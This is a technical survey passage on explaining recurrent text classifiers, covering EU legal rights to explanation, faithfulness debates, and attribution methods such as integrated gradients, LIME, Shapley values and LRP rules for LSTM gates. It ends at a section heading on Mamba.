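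Rudin doubted in 2018 whether the GDPR required explanations to be accurate, complete or faithful. The EU's Court of Justice answered part of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The assessment company disclosed a score that indicated very good credit standing, and explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form that would let her contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough.

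*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on its ruling, suggests that companies could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if the decision was not fully automated. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental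 rights.

The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. It moved the date for high-risk systems under Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 covers only these systems, so the right will probably take practical effect then. One could argue for an earlier start, because the Omnibus kept the Act's general date of August 2026 and postponed it only for certain obligations and types of system, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses.

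### Faithful or convincing

The Court of Justice wants a short explanation that describes what the system actually did. For a recurrent network, these aims can conflict. A full attribution assigns a score to every word of a long review. Few users would read them all, but a display of the top five omits the rest. If the method satisfies conservation, the scores sum to the logit, so the display can at least state the total for the omitted words. For example, if five words contribute 2.6 to a logit of 3.2, the others contribute 0.6. That total can still mislead, because it might be the sum of +4.0 and −3.4, so the display should give separate totals for and against the class.

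An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model, so developers can't establish faithfulness by measuring how people respond. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

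Human approval doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. They also reject tests that use the correct labels, because explanations have to work for wrong predictions too, and such tests favour explanations that match what the model should have done.

The imaginary system would help a user decide when to rely on a prediction, but it would be useless to someone contesting one, who would end up disputing words that hadn't influenced it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that setting. End users who want to challenge a decision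 therefore need faithfulness as much as researchers do, even though they can't check it themselves.

Making explanations more convincing can also hide errors. A faithful explanation often reveals a mistake because it looks odd, as when a model linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. A method tuned to always produce sensible-looking explanations would remove that warning. Lipton compares such tuning to admissions decisions in which people used words like "leadership" and "originality" to disguise discrimination.

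Treviso and Martins had to guard against a similar problem when they trained an explainer and a machine layperson together. The two models could have developed a private code, with one meaningless word for "positive" and another for "negative", and achieved a high success rate without explaining anything. Treviso and Martins therefore prevented the explainer from sending very common words such as "the". They also gave it the classifier's prediction less and less often during training, until it received the prediction only 20% of the time.

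Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. Such measurements suit researchers, who look for patterns across many texts and can tolerate some errors. They are less useful to a person contesting a single decision, unless they cover similar cases.

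### Interpretable models instead of explanations

Rudin concludes that people should not rely on explanations of opaque models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the model on every input would make the model unnecessary, so any explanation used alongside a model must be wrong on some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

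An explanation can match a model's outputs without showing how the model produced them. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the available data, a rule based on race could closely match the model's predictions and wrongly suggest that the model used race. Developers who rely on such explanations also have to troubleshoot two models, the original and the one that explains it.

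Rudin disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. On data from a Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors. She proposes a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

For text, the obvious interpretable model is a linear classifier with one weight per word. Some recurrent networks are also designed to provide an explanation with each prediction. Some of these use sparse attention, which sets many attention weights to exactly zero, and present the words with nonzero weights as the explanation. Others, called rationalizers, have one component that selects words from the text and passes only those to the classifier. Treviso and Martins compared the accuracy of these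 designs with that of an ordinary recurrent network with attention, using two sets of film reviews, one of news topics (AG News) and one of Yelp reviews.

| Classifier (accuracy in %) | SST | IMDb | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one weight per word | 82.54 | 88.96 | 95.62 | 68.78 |
| RNN, ordinary attention | 86.16 | 91.79 | 96.28 | 75.80 |
| RNN, sparse attention (sparsemax) | 86.27 | 91.52 | 96.37 | 75.72 |
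| Rationalizer of Lei and colleagues | 81.99 | 86.99 | 95.68 | 70.12 |
| Rationalizer of Bastings and colleagues | 84.13 | 91.06 | 96.38 | 74.36 |

On news topics, the linear model is within a percentage point of the best network, so it would arguably be the better choice under Rudin's rule. On Yelp it is seven points worse than the ordinary RNN, and the rule would permit the network unless one of the self-explaining designs qualified. Sparse attention barely reduces accuracy, but a word with zero weight may still influence the result through its neighbours' hidden states.

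Rationalizers offer a firmer guarantee because the classifier never sees the discarded words. However, they lose accuracy on three of the four datasets, and the older design does worse than the linear model on both sets of film reviews. Their explanation is also incomplete. It doesn't show whether each selected word counts for or against the prediction, and the selected words may pass through another recurrent network that uses them in ways we can't see. Rudin makes much the same criticism of heat maps of photographs.

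Jacovi and Goldberg reply to Rudin that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They note that researchers once described attention in those terms too, and argue that self-explaining models should pass the same tests of faithfulness as post-hoc methods. Lipton questions whether even linear models are interpretable, because nobody can grasp tens of thousands of weights at once and the weights depend on what else the model includes. For example, the weight that links vaccination with the risk of flu can change sign when developers add indicators of old age or weak immunity. He also warns that insisting on transparency could mean giving up accuracy that would benefit patients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who work on translation, argue that requiring a transparent model is often too restrictive.

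Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests, and her claim that these models are rarely less accurate is mainly about such data. Interpretable models are harder to build for raw text. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists disentangling neural networks, so that their internal parts correspond to separate concepts, as one of ten technical challenges for the field. Until researchers solve it, anyone who needs the accuracy of a recurrent network, or already uses one, depends on post-hoc methods.

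Her argument about imitation also applies most directly to methods that train a second, simpler model to copy the first. REAT computes its scores from the network's own states and gates, so it has no second model that could copy the outputs for the wrong reasons. But it still needs a rule for dividing the credit among the words, and a bad rule would mislead a judge or a developer just as badly.

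## Scores from gradients and from altered inputs

REAT relies on how a recurrent network updates its state. More general methods treat the network as a function $f$ that turns the word vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$ into one number, usually the logit of the target class. They either compute the gradient of $f$ at the given text, or alter the text and run the network again, so the same code works for an LSTM, a GRU or a transformer.

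### Gradients

The gradient $\nabla_{x_t} f$ contains the derivative of the output with respect to each coordinate of word $t$'s embedding. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, yields it for every word at once. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, describe two ways to turn it into a single score per word:

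$$S_{\text{grad}}(x_t) = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f \rVert^2, \qquad S_{\text{grad} \times \text{input}}(x_t) = (\nabla_{x_t} f) \cdot x_t$$

The squared gradient measures sensitivity to small changes in a word, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether the word counts for or against the class. It can also miss differences between words. In a linear classifier that adds up the embeddings and multiplies the sum by a weight vector $w$, the gradient is $w$ for every word, so "tedious" and "the" get the same score. Gradient times input gives $w \cdot x_t$, which is exactly what word $t$ adds to the logit.

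For a recurrent network, the product of gradient and input only approximates the effect of removing a word. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, derive it from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the network with a linear approximation around the given text. This approximation is accurate for small changes but can be inaccurate for large ones, such as removing a word.

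### Occlusion and omission

Occlusion makes the large change directly. It replaces the word's vector with zeros and measures how far the output falls:

$$S_{\text{occ}}(x_t) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_t = 0)$$

This needs one extra run per word. Since each run also takes $T$ steps, the cost grows with the square of the text's length.

Arras and colleagues allow either the logit or the probability as the output, and the choice can change how important a word appears. Suppose that, in a two-class classifier, occluding a word lowers the margin between the logits from 8 to 6. The probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.75%, so the word looks unimportant when judged by probability.

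Omission deletes the word instead of replacing its vector with zeros. The two operations differ in a recurrent network because a zero vector still triggers an update. A plain network that receives $x_t = 0$ computes $h_t = \tanh(V h_{t-1} + b)$, which transforms the memory of earlier words, while omission skips the step. Arras and colleagues left omission out of their comparison because it had done worse in an earlier comparison.

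Both operations also change every later state. If we remove "not" from "I do not dislike cabin cruisers", the network processes "dislike" from a different state, and the score of "not" includes the effect of that change. Occlusion scores can therefore count the same effect twice. For $f = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs at 1, zeroing either input reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1.

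### Saturation and integrated gradients

Suppose the network is a single unit, $f(x) = \tanh(x)$, with an input of 3. The output is 0.995, and all of it comes from $x$, since $\tanh(0) = 0$. But the curve is almost flat at 3, with a slope of 0.0099, so gradient times input gives only 3 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.03. This problem is called saturation. The input has already pushed the output close to its limit, so small changes to the input barely affect the output. Gated networks contain a tanh or a logistic function at nearly every stage, so saturation can occur in many places.

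Occlusion gives the right answer here, 0.995, but it fails in a similar example with two inputs. For $f = \tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs at 3, the output is about 1.000. Zeroing either input leaves $\tanh(3) = 0.995$, so each input scores 0.005, and the two scores add up to only 1% of the output. The same can happen with a review that praises a film twice, because removing one compliment leaves the other to support the prediction.

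Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, handles both cases. It starts from a baseline $x'$, such as a text of zero vectors, moves in a straight line to the real text and averages the gradient on the way:

$$S_{\text{IG}}(x_t) = (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big) \, d\alpha$$

The path crosses the steep part of the curve, which the gradient at the end point misses.

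| Method | Score of $x$ in $\tanh(x)$ | Score of each input in $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 0.0001 | below 0.000001 |
| Gradient times input | 0.030 | 0.00007 |
| Occlusion | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.995 | 0.500 |

The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_{\text{IG}}(x_t) = f(x) - f(x')$$

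The literature calls this completeness. It is equivalent to conservation when the baseline's output is zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) lists two further principles behind the method. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for an input if switching only that input from its baseline value to its value in the text changes the prediction, and a zero score if the network does not depend on it. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Plain gradients violate sensitivity, as *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) notes. The saturated tanh is nearly an example.

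Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points on the path, so the method needs $m$ forward and backward passes. With one step and a zero baseline it reduces to gradient times input, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out. If each step uses the gradient at the end farther from the baseline, an input of 3 to $\tanh$ gets a score of 0.03 with one step, 0.85 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) chose 300 steps for a transformer that rates how goal-directed a text is. Explaining one short tweet then took about 0.45 seconds.

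### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, needs no gradients. It deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each shortened text and fits a linear model to the results. A mask $z$ records which words remain, with 1 for a word that stays and 0 for one that goes. LIME chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( f(z) - b - \sum_{t} w_t z_t \Big)^2$$

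where $f(z)$ is the output for the shortened text and $\pi(z)$ is larger for texts that resemble the original. The weight $w_t$ is the score of word $t$. The number of runs depends on how many masks the user samples, and the classifier can sit behind a company's interface that returns only predictions.

The similarity weighting strongly affects the scores. With two words and $f = \tanh(x_1 + x_2)$, there are four masks. If all four have equal weight, each word scores 0.5, as with integrated gradients. If the mask that deletes both words has almost no weight, the linear model fits the other three, and each word scores 0.005, as with occlusion. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also reports that LIME's explanations are sensitive to the random sample and to how the linear model is fitted.

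Rudin's objection to using a second model to imitate the first applies fully to LIME. Du and colleagues extend it to gradients and occlusion. They argue that all three methods approximate the network in the neighbourhood of one text, with no guarantee that the approximation reflects how the network reached its decision. A developer who uses LIME can at least measure how well the linear model predicts the network's output on new masks, but a good fit does not show the steps the network took to produce that output.

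### Shapley values and TimeSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a reward among players who earned it together. Applied to text, the players are words. We start from a text in which a neutral value replaces every word, put the real words back one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes at each step. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

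$$S_{\text{Sh}}(x_t) = \sum_{A \subseteq \{1,\dots,T\} \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|A|! \, (T - |A| - 1)!}{T!} \big( f(A \cup \{t\}) - f(A) \big)$$

Here $f(A)$ is the output when only the words in $A$ have their real values. In the example with two inputs, the first input added raises the output by 0.995 and the second raises it by 0.005, so each input averages 0.5 over the two possible orders.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can give different scores. For $f = x_1^2 x_2$ with both inputs at 1 and a zero baseline, the Shapley values are ½ and ½, while integrated gradients gives ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$. Both pairs of scores add up to the output, 1.

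*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) summarises Lundberg and Lee's 2017 case for Shapley values. Among explanations that add up one score per input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores account for the whole output (local accuracy), an absent input gets a score of zero (missingness), and an input whose contribution grows never gets a lower score (consistency).

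The price is computation. A text of 20 words has over a million subsets, and one of 40 words has over a trillion. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP therefore samples masks and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with a particular weighting:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{m - 1}{\binom{m}{|z|} \, |z| \, (m - |z|)}$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs and $|z|$ the number that keep their real values. With ten words, a mask that keeps one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. The masks that keep all or none have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly at both ends.

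KernelSHAP scores the features of a single input. In a recurrent network, that input is the current step, and the hidden state is held fixed, so earlier steps receive no score. Treating the hidden state as an extra feature would give the entire past a single score. TimeSHAP, by Bento and colleagues, instead works on the whole sequence. It replaces chosen steps, or chosen features across all steps, with their averages in the training data and runs the network from the beginning.

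One test of the method used a GRU that detects when criminals take over bank accounts. Each step in its input is an event, such as a login, a transaction or a change of settings. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the model's score and earlier ones for 59%. In one sequence of 286 events, the transaction under review contributed 0.001 to a score of 0.84, while a change of account settings four steps earlier contributed 0.48. A login and then transactions followed that change, a pattern that fraud analysts know from stolen accounts.

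The median sequence had about 139 events, so 32,000 sampled masks cover only a tiny fraction of its $2^{139}$ combinations. TimeSHAP therefore splits each history into an older and a recent block, looks for a split where the older block scores below a tolerance, and treats that block as a single event. Scoring each split takes only four model runs. With the tolerance at 0.025, the median length fell to 14 events, and the share of sequences short enough for exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%. The spread of the scores over ten runs, relative to their mean, fell from 1.71 to 0.98, so it was still about as large as the scores themselves.

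This shortcut suits fraud detection better than film reviews. Praise and complaints at the start of a review could cancel out, and the block that contains them would then score near zero and drop out of the explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to models that make a prediction at every step, and explains each prediction from the steps up to that point. It applies the method to drug resistance in intensive care patients.

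### Vanishing saliency

Gradient methods have a weakness that is specific to recurrent networks. The gradient for an early word has to pass back through all the later steps:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_T} \, J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1} \, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

The same shrinking product that makes training difficult can thus make early words look irrelevant. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue that gates do not solve this problem. They approximate each factor $J_i$ by $o_i \odot (1 - \tanh^2(c_i)) \odot f_i$, where $f_i$ is the forget gate, when the terms that run through the weight matrices shrink toward zero. The approximation is always below 1.

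The decay can be slower than that formula suggests. Along the direct route through the cell state, the output gate and the tanh enter only once, at the end, and each earlier step multiplies only by the forget gate. How much survives therefore depends on how close to 1 that gate stays in the trained network.

The experiments show that the loss can be severe. Ismail and colleagues generated sequences of 100 steps that contained only noise, except for a block of values that revealed the class. They then compared the gradients with the known position of the block, using a score from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. When the block lay in steps 30 to 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, so it must have used those steps. The overlap score was 0.000. With the block in the last 30 steps, accuracy was 100% and the score 0.019. (With the block at the start, the LSTM did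 little better than chance, so its gradients there say nothing about the explanation method.)

They found the same bias in brain scans. An LSTM used recordings that ended with a rest period to identify which task a person was performing. The rest period alone was not enough to identify the task better than chance, yet more than 70% of the features with the highest gradients came from it. Removing the 10% of features with the highest gradients lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%.

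Their remedy lets every step of the LSTM attend directly to earlier inputs, which gives the gradient a shorter route. On the block in the middle, the overlap score rose to 0.124. When they used the modified network's top features to choose what to remove from the scans, the ordinary LSTM lost 6% in accuracy instead of 2%. But the remedy requires a new architecture and retraining, so it can't explain a network already in use.

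Gradient times input has the same problem, since it multiplies the word's vector by the same weakened gradient. Integrated gradients may be less affected where gates are more open at other points on its path, but Ismail and colleagues tested only the plain gradient. Occlusion doesn't use the backward pass, so it can detect the effect of an early word if removing that word changes the output.

### Texts unlike the training data

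Occlusion and LIME have a different weakness because they run the network on texts that nobody would write. In an example from Mihaila and colleagues, deleting words turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". A network trained on natural sentences may respond erratically to such fragments, and its errors affect the scores. In a recurrent network, an unusual state at one word also affects how the network processes all the words after it.

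Removing more words at once would reveal the effect of compliments that are redundant with each other, but it makes the text less like normal language and can remove too much evidence. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a method whose masks delete half the words on average by default. On IMDb reviews, it often removed the words that supported the decision, and it matched occlusion only when set to delete far fewer words.

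*LIME-LLM* uses a large language model to replace selected words with fluent text instead of deleting them, leaving the other words unchanged. It generates 20 variants for each explanation, half intended to keep the predicted class and half to change it. The scores agreed better with words that people had marked as important, but this is evidence only of plausibility. The language model is also given the target class, and the method tends to mask words such as strong sentiment terms. The language model's associations between words and classes could therefore push the scores towards human judgement, regardless of what the classifier does.

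Other recent methods make smaller changes. *MASE* (2025) multiplies each word's embedding by a random factor around 1, and *Noiser* (2025) adds noise of limited size to the inputs of language models. The altered inputs stay closer to the original, but saturation becomes a problem again. For example, changing an input of 3 by up to 10% in either direction keeps $\tanh(x)$ between 0.991 and 0.997.

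Plain occlusion is still appealing when developers can't see inside a model. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) applies it to six models through their prediction interfaces, then checks whether the explanations stay stable when words are misspelled, replaced with synonyms or left out.

### The choice of baseline

A word's score always depends on the baseline it is compared with. For $\tanh(x)$ at 3, integrated gradients gives 0.995 from a baseline of 0, 0.031 from a baseline of 2 and 1.990 from a baseline of −3. Each score is correct for its own baseline. Pixels have a natural zero in black, but the choice of baseline still matters. In tests on photographs, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reported quality scores for integrated gradients of 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with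 a blurred copy.

Choosing a baseline is harder for words. A zero vector is not the embedding of any word, and an LSTM's biases still produce an output for a text made of zero vectors. If that output is 0.8 and the review's logit is 3.2, the scores sum to the difference, 2.4, and a display of the scores should show this total.

Murdoch and colleagues used sequences of full stops as baselines for their LSTMs. The network has seen full stops before, but it is unlikely to have seen forty in a row. They chose this baseline only after long experimentation and advice from the method's inventors, and they also had to divide each review's scores by their standard deviation. Even so, numerical problems made the scores unusable for about 6% of their Yelp samples, which they excluded.

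Aghababaei and colleagues chose zero vectors as the baseline for their transformer after also trying padding tokens, the average embedding and the mask token, a placeholder for hidden words. The differences were small, but the mask token consistently did worst when they removed the highest-scoring words and measured the effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) prefers the mask token because it appeared constantly in its model's training, where the model learned to treat it as missing information. It argues that zero vectors and padding have no such meaning for models that only predict the next word. The transformer in the first study derives from RoBERTa, which was also trained on masked text, so such training does not guarantee that the mask token is a good baseline. An ordinary LSTM classifier has no mask token.

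The same choice arises in occlusion, LIME and Shapley methods whenever they blank, delete or average a word. Researchers can average over many baselines instead of choosing one. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which draws its baselines from a reference distribution, usually the data itself, and averages the results. This makes the scores more stable, but they compare the review with a mixture of other reviews, so their meaning depends on which reviews the developer included.

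## Passing relevance back through the gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the logit that the network computed for a text and passes it back, layer by layer, to the words. It needs neither a baseline nor altered texts. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for networks without recurrence, such as image classifiers. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) extended it to LSTMs and GRUs. This required a new rule for the gates, because a gate multiplies its input and the existing rules covered weighted sums.

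### From the logit to the words

The quantity that LRP passes back is known as relevance. At the start, the output unit of the target class has a relevance equal to its logit, and the other output units have none. Consider a linear layer that computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where output $j$ has relevance $R_j$. The epsilon rule divides $R_j$ among the inputs according to what each one added to the sum:

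$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The stabiliser $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose two inputs add 3 and −2 to an output and the bias adds 0.5, so that $z_j = 1.5$. If the output has a relevance of 0.6 and $\epsilon$ is 0, the inputs receive 1.2 and −0.8. The remaining 0.2 goes to the bias and is not assigned to any word.

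LRP passes relevance unchanged through an activation function such as tanh, which avoids the saturation problem of gradients. In the saturated examples $\tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$, it gives the same scores as integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

In a recurrent network, LRP treats every time step as a layer. It divides the relevance that reaches step $t$ between the word $x_t$ and the previous state, then passes the state's share further back. A word's score is the sum of the relevance assigned to the coordinates of its embedding. LRP computes all the scores in one forward and one backward pass, so it needs much less computation than occlusion for long texts.

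Without biases and the stabiliser, the scores would add up exactly to the logit. Arras and colleagues assign the biases a share of the relevance by default, but also tried a version that spreads this share evenly over a layer's inputs. In the example, the inputs would then receive 1.3 and −0.7, which add up to 0.6. This restores conservation, but it credits words with a constant that the network adds regardless of the text.

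The stabiliser matters most when large contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99 and the output has a relevance of 1, the inputs receive 300 and −299 without a stabiliser. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the value that Arras and colleagues used, they receive about 273 and −272, and 9% of the relevance is lost. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, they receive only about 27 and −27, but 91% is lost. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) note in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* that a large stabiliser tends to keep only the most salient parts of an explanation.

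### Four ways to divide a product

An LSTM's new cell state is the sum of two products, $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ and $i_t \odot g_t$, and the epsilon rule can divide the cell state's relevance between them. In the earlier example, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85, the old memory receives 97% of the relevance and the new content 3%. LRP then needs a rule to divide each product's relevance $R_p$ between the gate $z_g$ and the signal $z_s$, the value that the gate multiplies. The last column of the table shows the shares of $R_p$ when the gate is 0.9 and the signal is −0.5.

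| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate and signal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g + z_s} R_p$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g + z_s} R_p$ | 2.25 and −1.25 |
| Absolute-proportional | $\frac{\lvert z_g \rvert}{\lvert z_g \rvert + \lvert z_s \rvert} R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s \rvert}{\lvert z_g \rvert + \lvert z_s \rvert} R_p$ | 0.64 and 0.36 |
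| Half | $0.5 \, R_p$ | $0.5 \, R_p$ | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All four rules satisfy conservation, but they differ even in the sign they give the signal's share. Arras and colleagues proposed signal-take-all in 2017. Ding and colleagues used the proportional rule for translation, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues used the half rule in reinforcement learning.

The proportional rule treats the product as if it were a sum. With a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.5, the product is −0.45 and gets its sign from the signal, but the signal's share has the opposite sign to the product's relevance. The shares can also become very large. If the gate were 0.49, the denominator would be −0.01 and the shares −49 for the gate and 50 for the signal. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, the proportional rule needed a stabiliser of 0.2 instead of 0.001 to remain numerically stable. A stabiliser of 0.2 absorbs a third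 of the relevance in the first example.

Using absolute values prevents the explosion, but it still means comparing two numbers that have different roles. A fully open gate, with a value of 1, would receive 91% of the relevance when the signal is 0.1, only because 1 is larger than 0.1.

### The case for giving gates nothing

Under signal-take-all, the gate still affects relevance because it scales the signal in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product receives little relevance from the sum it belongs to. In the memory example, the new content receives 3% of the relevance because its input gate is 0.1. With the gate at 0.9, it would receive 20%.

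Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, put the same idea differently: they treat a gate as a weight that changes from one time step to the next. For each coordinate, the relevance of the candidate is then

$$R(g_t) = R(c_t) \, \frac{i_t \, g_t}{c_t + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(c_t)}$$

which is the epsilon rule with the input gate in the place of the weight.

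Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues add a mathematical argument based on deep Taylor decomposition. This framework finds the nearest point at which the product of gate and signal would be zero, and assigns relevance to the inputs that must change to reach it. The gate's logistic function never reaches zero, so the product can be zero only if the signal is zero. The nearest such point therefore leaves the gate unchanged, and the gate receives no relevance.

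This derivation is only approximate for a standard LSTM, because it replaces tanh with a straight line. For example, tanh turns a weighted sum of −0.549 into a signal of −0.5. With a gate of 0.9, the actual product is −0.45, but the straight line gives −0.494. The gap widens as the signal saturates. It disappears if the LSTM uses the identity function instead of tanh, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

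Sending relevance into a gate also causes a practical problem. The logistic function turns a weighted sum of 0 into a gate value of 0.5, so a gate can receive substantial relevance while the sum inside it is close to zero. The epsilon rule then produces huge shares of opposite sign, as when the terms in the sum are 3 and −2.99. Signal-take-all avoids this problem for the signal because tanh turns 0 into 0, so the relevance shrinks along with the sum. On LSTMs, signal-take-all also did far better than the other three rules in arithmetic and word-deletion tests.

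With signal-take-all, relevance can also be followed through time. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues analysed a simplified LSTM in which the candidate depends only on the current word. In this model, the relevance of old content is proportional to its original value multiplied by the forget gate values at every later step, so an early word loses relevance only to the extent that the memory has lost its content.

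They also propose LSTMs that are easier to explain, with the forget gate fixed at 1, a candidate that is always positive, and gates that receive no direct input from the current word. These networks must be trained from scratch, so the changes can't help explain one that is already trained.

### When "not" acts through a gate

If a word changes a prediction only by opening or closing a gate, signal-take-all gives it no relevance. Suppose "good" has the same candidate value of 0.8 as "fun" in the earlier example, and a preceding "not" lowers the input gate from 0.9 to 0.1. The memory then gains 0.08 instead of 0.72. If "not" has no other effect, the rule gives 0.08 to "good" and zero to "not". These scores add up correctly, even though removing "not" would raise the value by 0.64.

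Giving the gate half of the relevance makes the result worse here. A gate of 0.9 corresponds to a weighted sum of about 2.2, and a gate of 0.1 to about −2.2, so "not" must have added −4.4 to the sum. The half rule sends 0.04 to the gate, and the epsilon rule multiplies this by −4.4/−2.2 = 2. The word "not" therefore receives +0.08, as if it were evidence for the positive class. LRP divides up only the value that the network computed, which excludes the 0.64 that the gate blocked.

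In a real LSTM, "not" also changes the hidden state, from which the network computes the candidate for the next word, and signal-take-all sends relevance along that path. In their comparison of explanation methods, Arras and colleagues averaged the scores for 213 two-word phrases in which a negation preceded a positive word and the LSTM predicted "negative". The negation averaged 2.5 towards the negative class, and the positive word averaged −1.4. In 1,745 phrases of the type "not very good", the three words averaged 2.74, −0.34 and −2.00, in that order.

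The sign of a negation word's relevance score also depended on what followed it. In the 2017 experiments, with "very negative" as the target class, "not" and "n't" had negative scores before words such as "waste" and "horrible" and positive scores before "funny" and "good". Signal-take-all can therefore pick up negation in a trained LSTM. However, the phrase averages come from cases where the LSTM predicted the expected sentiment, and they do not show how much of the negation's effect went through the gates without receiving a score.

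### Why LRP differs from gradient times input

Some researchers have described LRP as equivalent to gradient times input, which is true if the epsilon rule has no stabiliser and the network's only nonlinear operations are ReLU and max pooling (which keeps the largest of several values). ReLU's slope equals its output divided by its input, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Passing relevance back unchanged therefore gives the same result as multiplying by the slope. Of the networks Poerner and colleagues tested, only the convolutional ones, which have no recurrence, met the condition on nonlinear operations.

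In an LSTM, gradient times input fails to conserve relevance in two ways. At an input of 3, $\tanh$ has a slope of 0.0099, but its output divided by its input is 0.332, so gradient times input gives much less than the output. At a product, gradient times input assigns the whole value to each factor. With a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.5, both receive −0.45, so the total is −0.9 although the product is −0.45. Arras and colleagues therefore consider an earlier comparison by Ancona and colleagues inconclusive for recurrent networks, because it used ordinary gradients at the products and so did not conserve relevance.

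The two methods can still share software. If the backward pass treats every gate as a constant and replaces the slope of tanh with $\tanh(z)/z$, gradient times input gives exactly the signal-take-all scores for $\epsilon = 0$.

### Repairing conservation in Mamba

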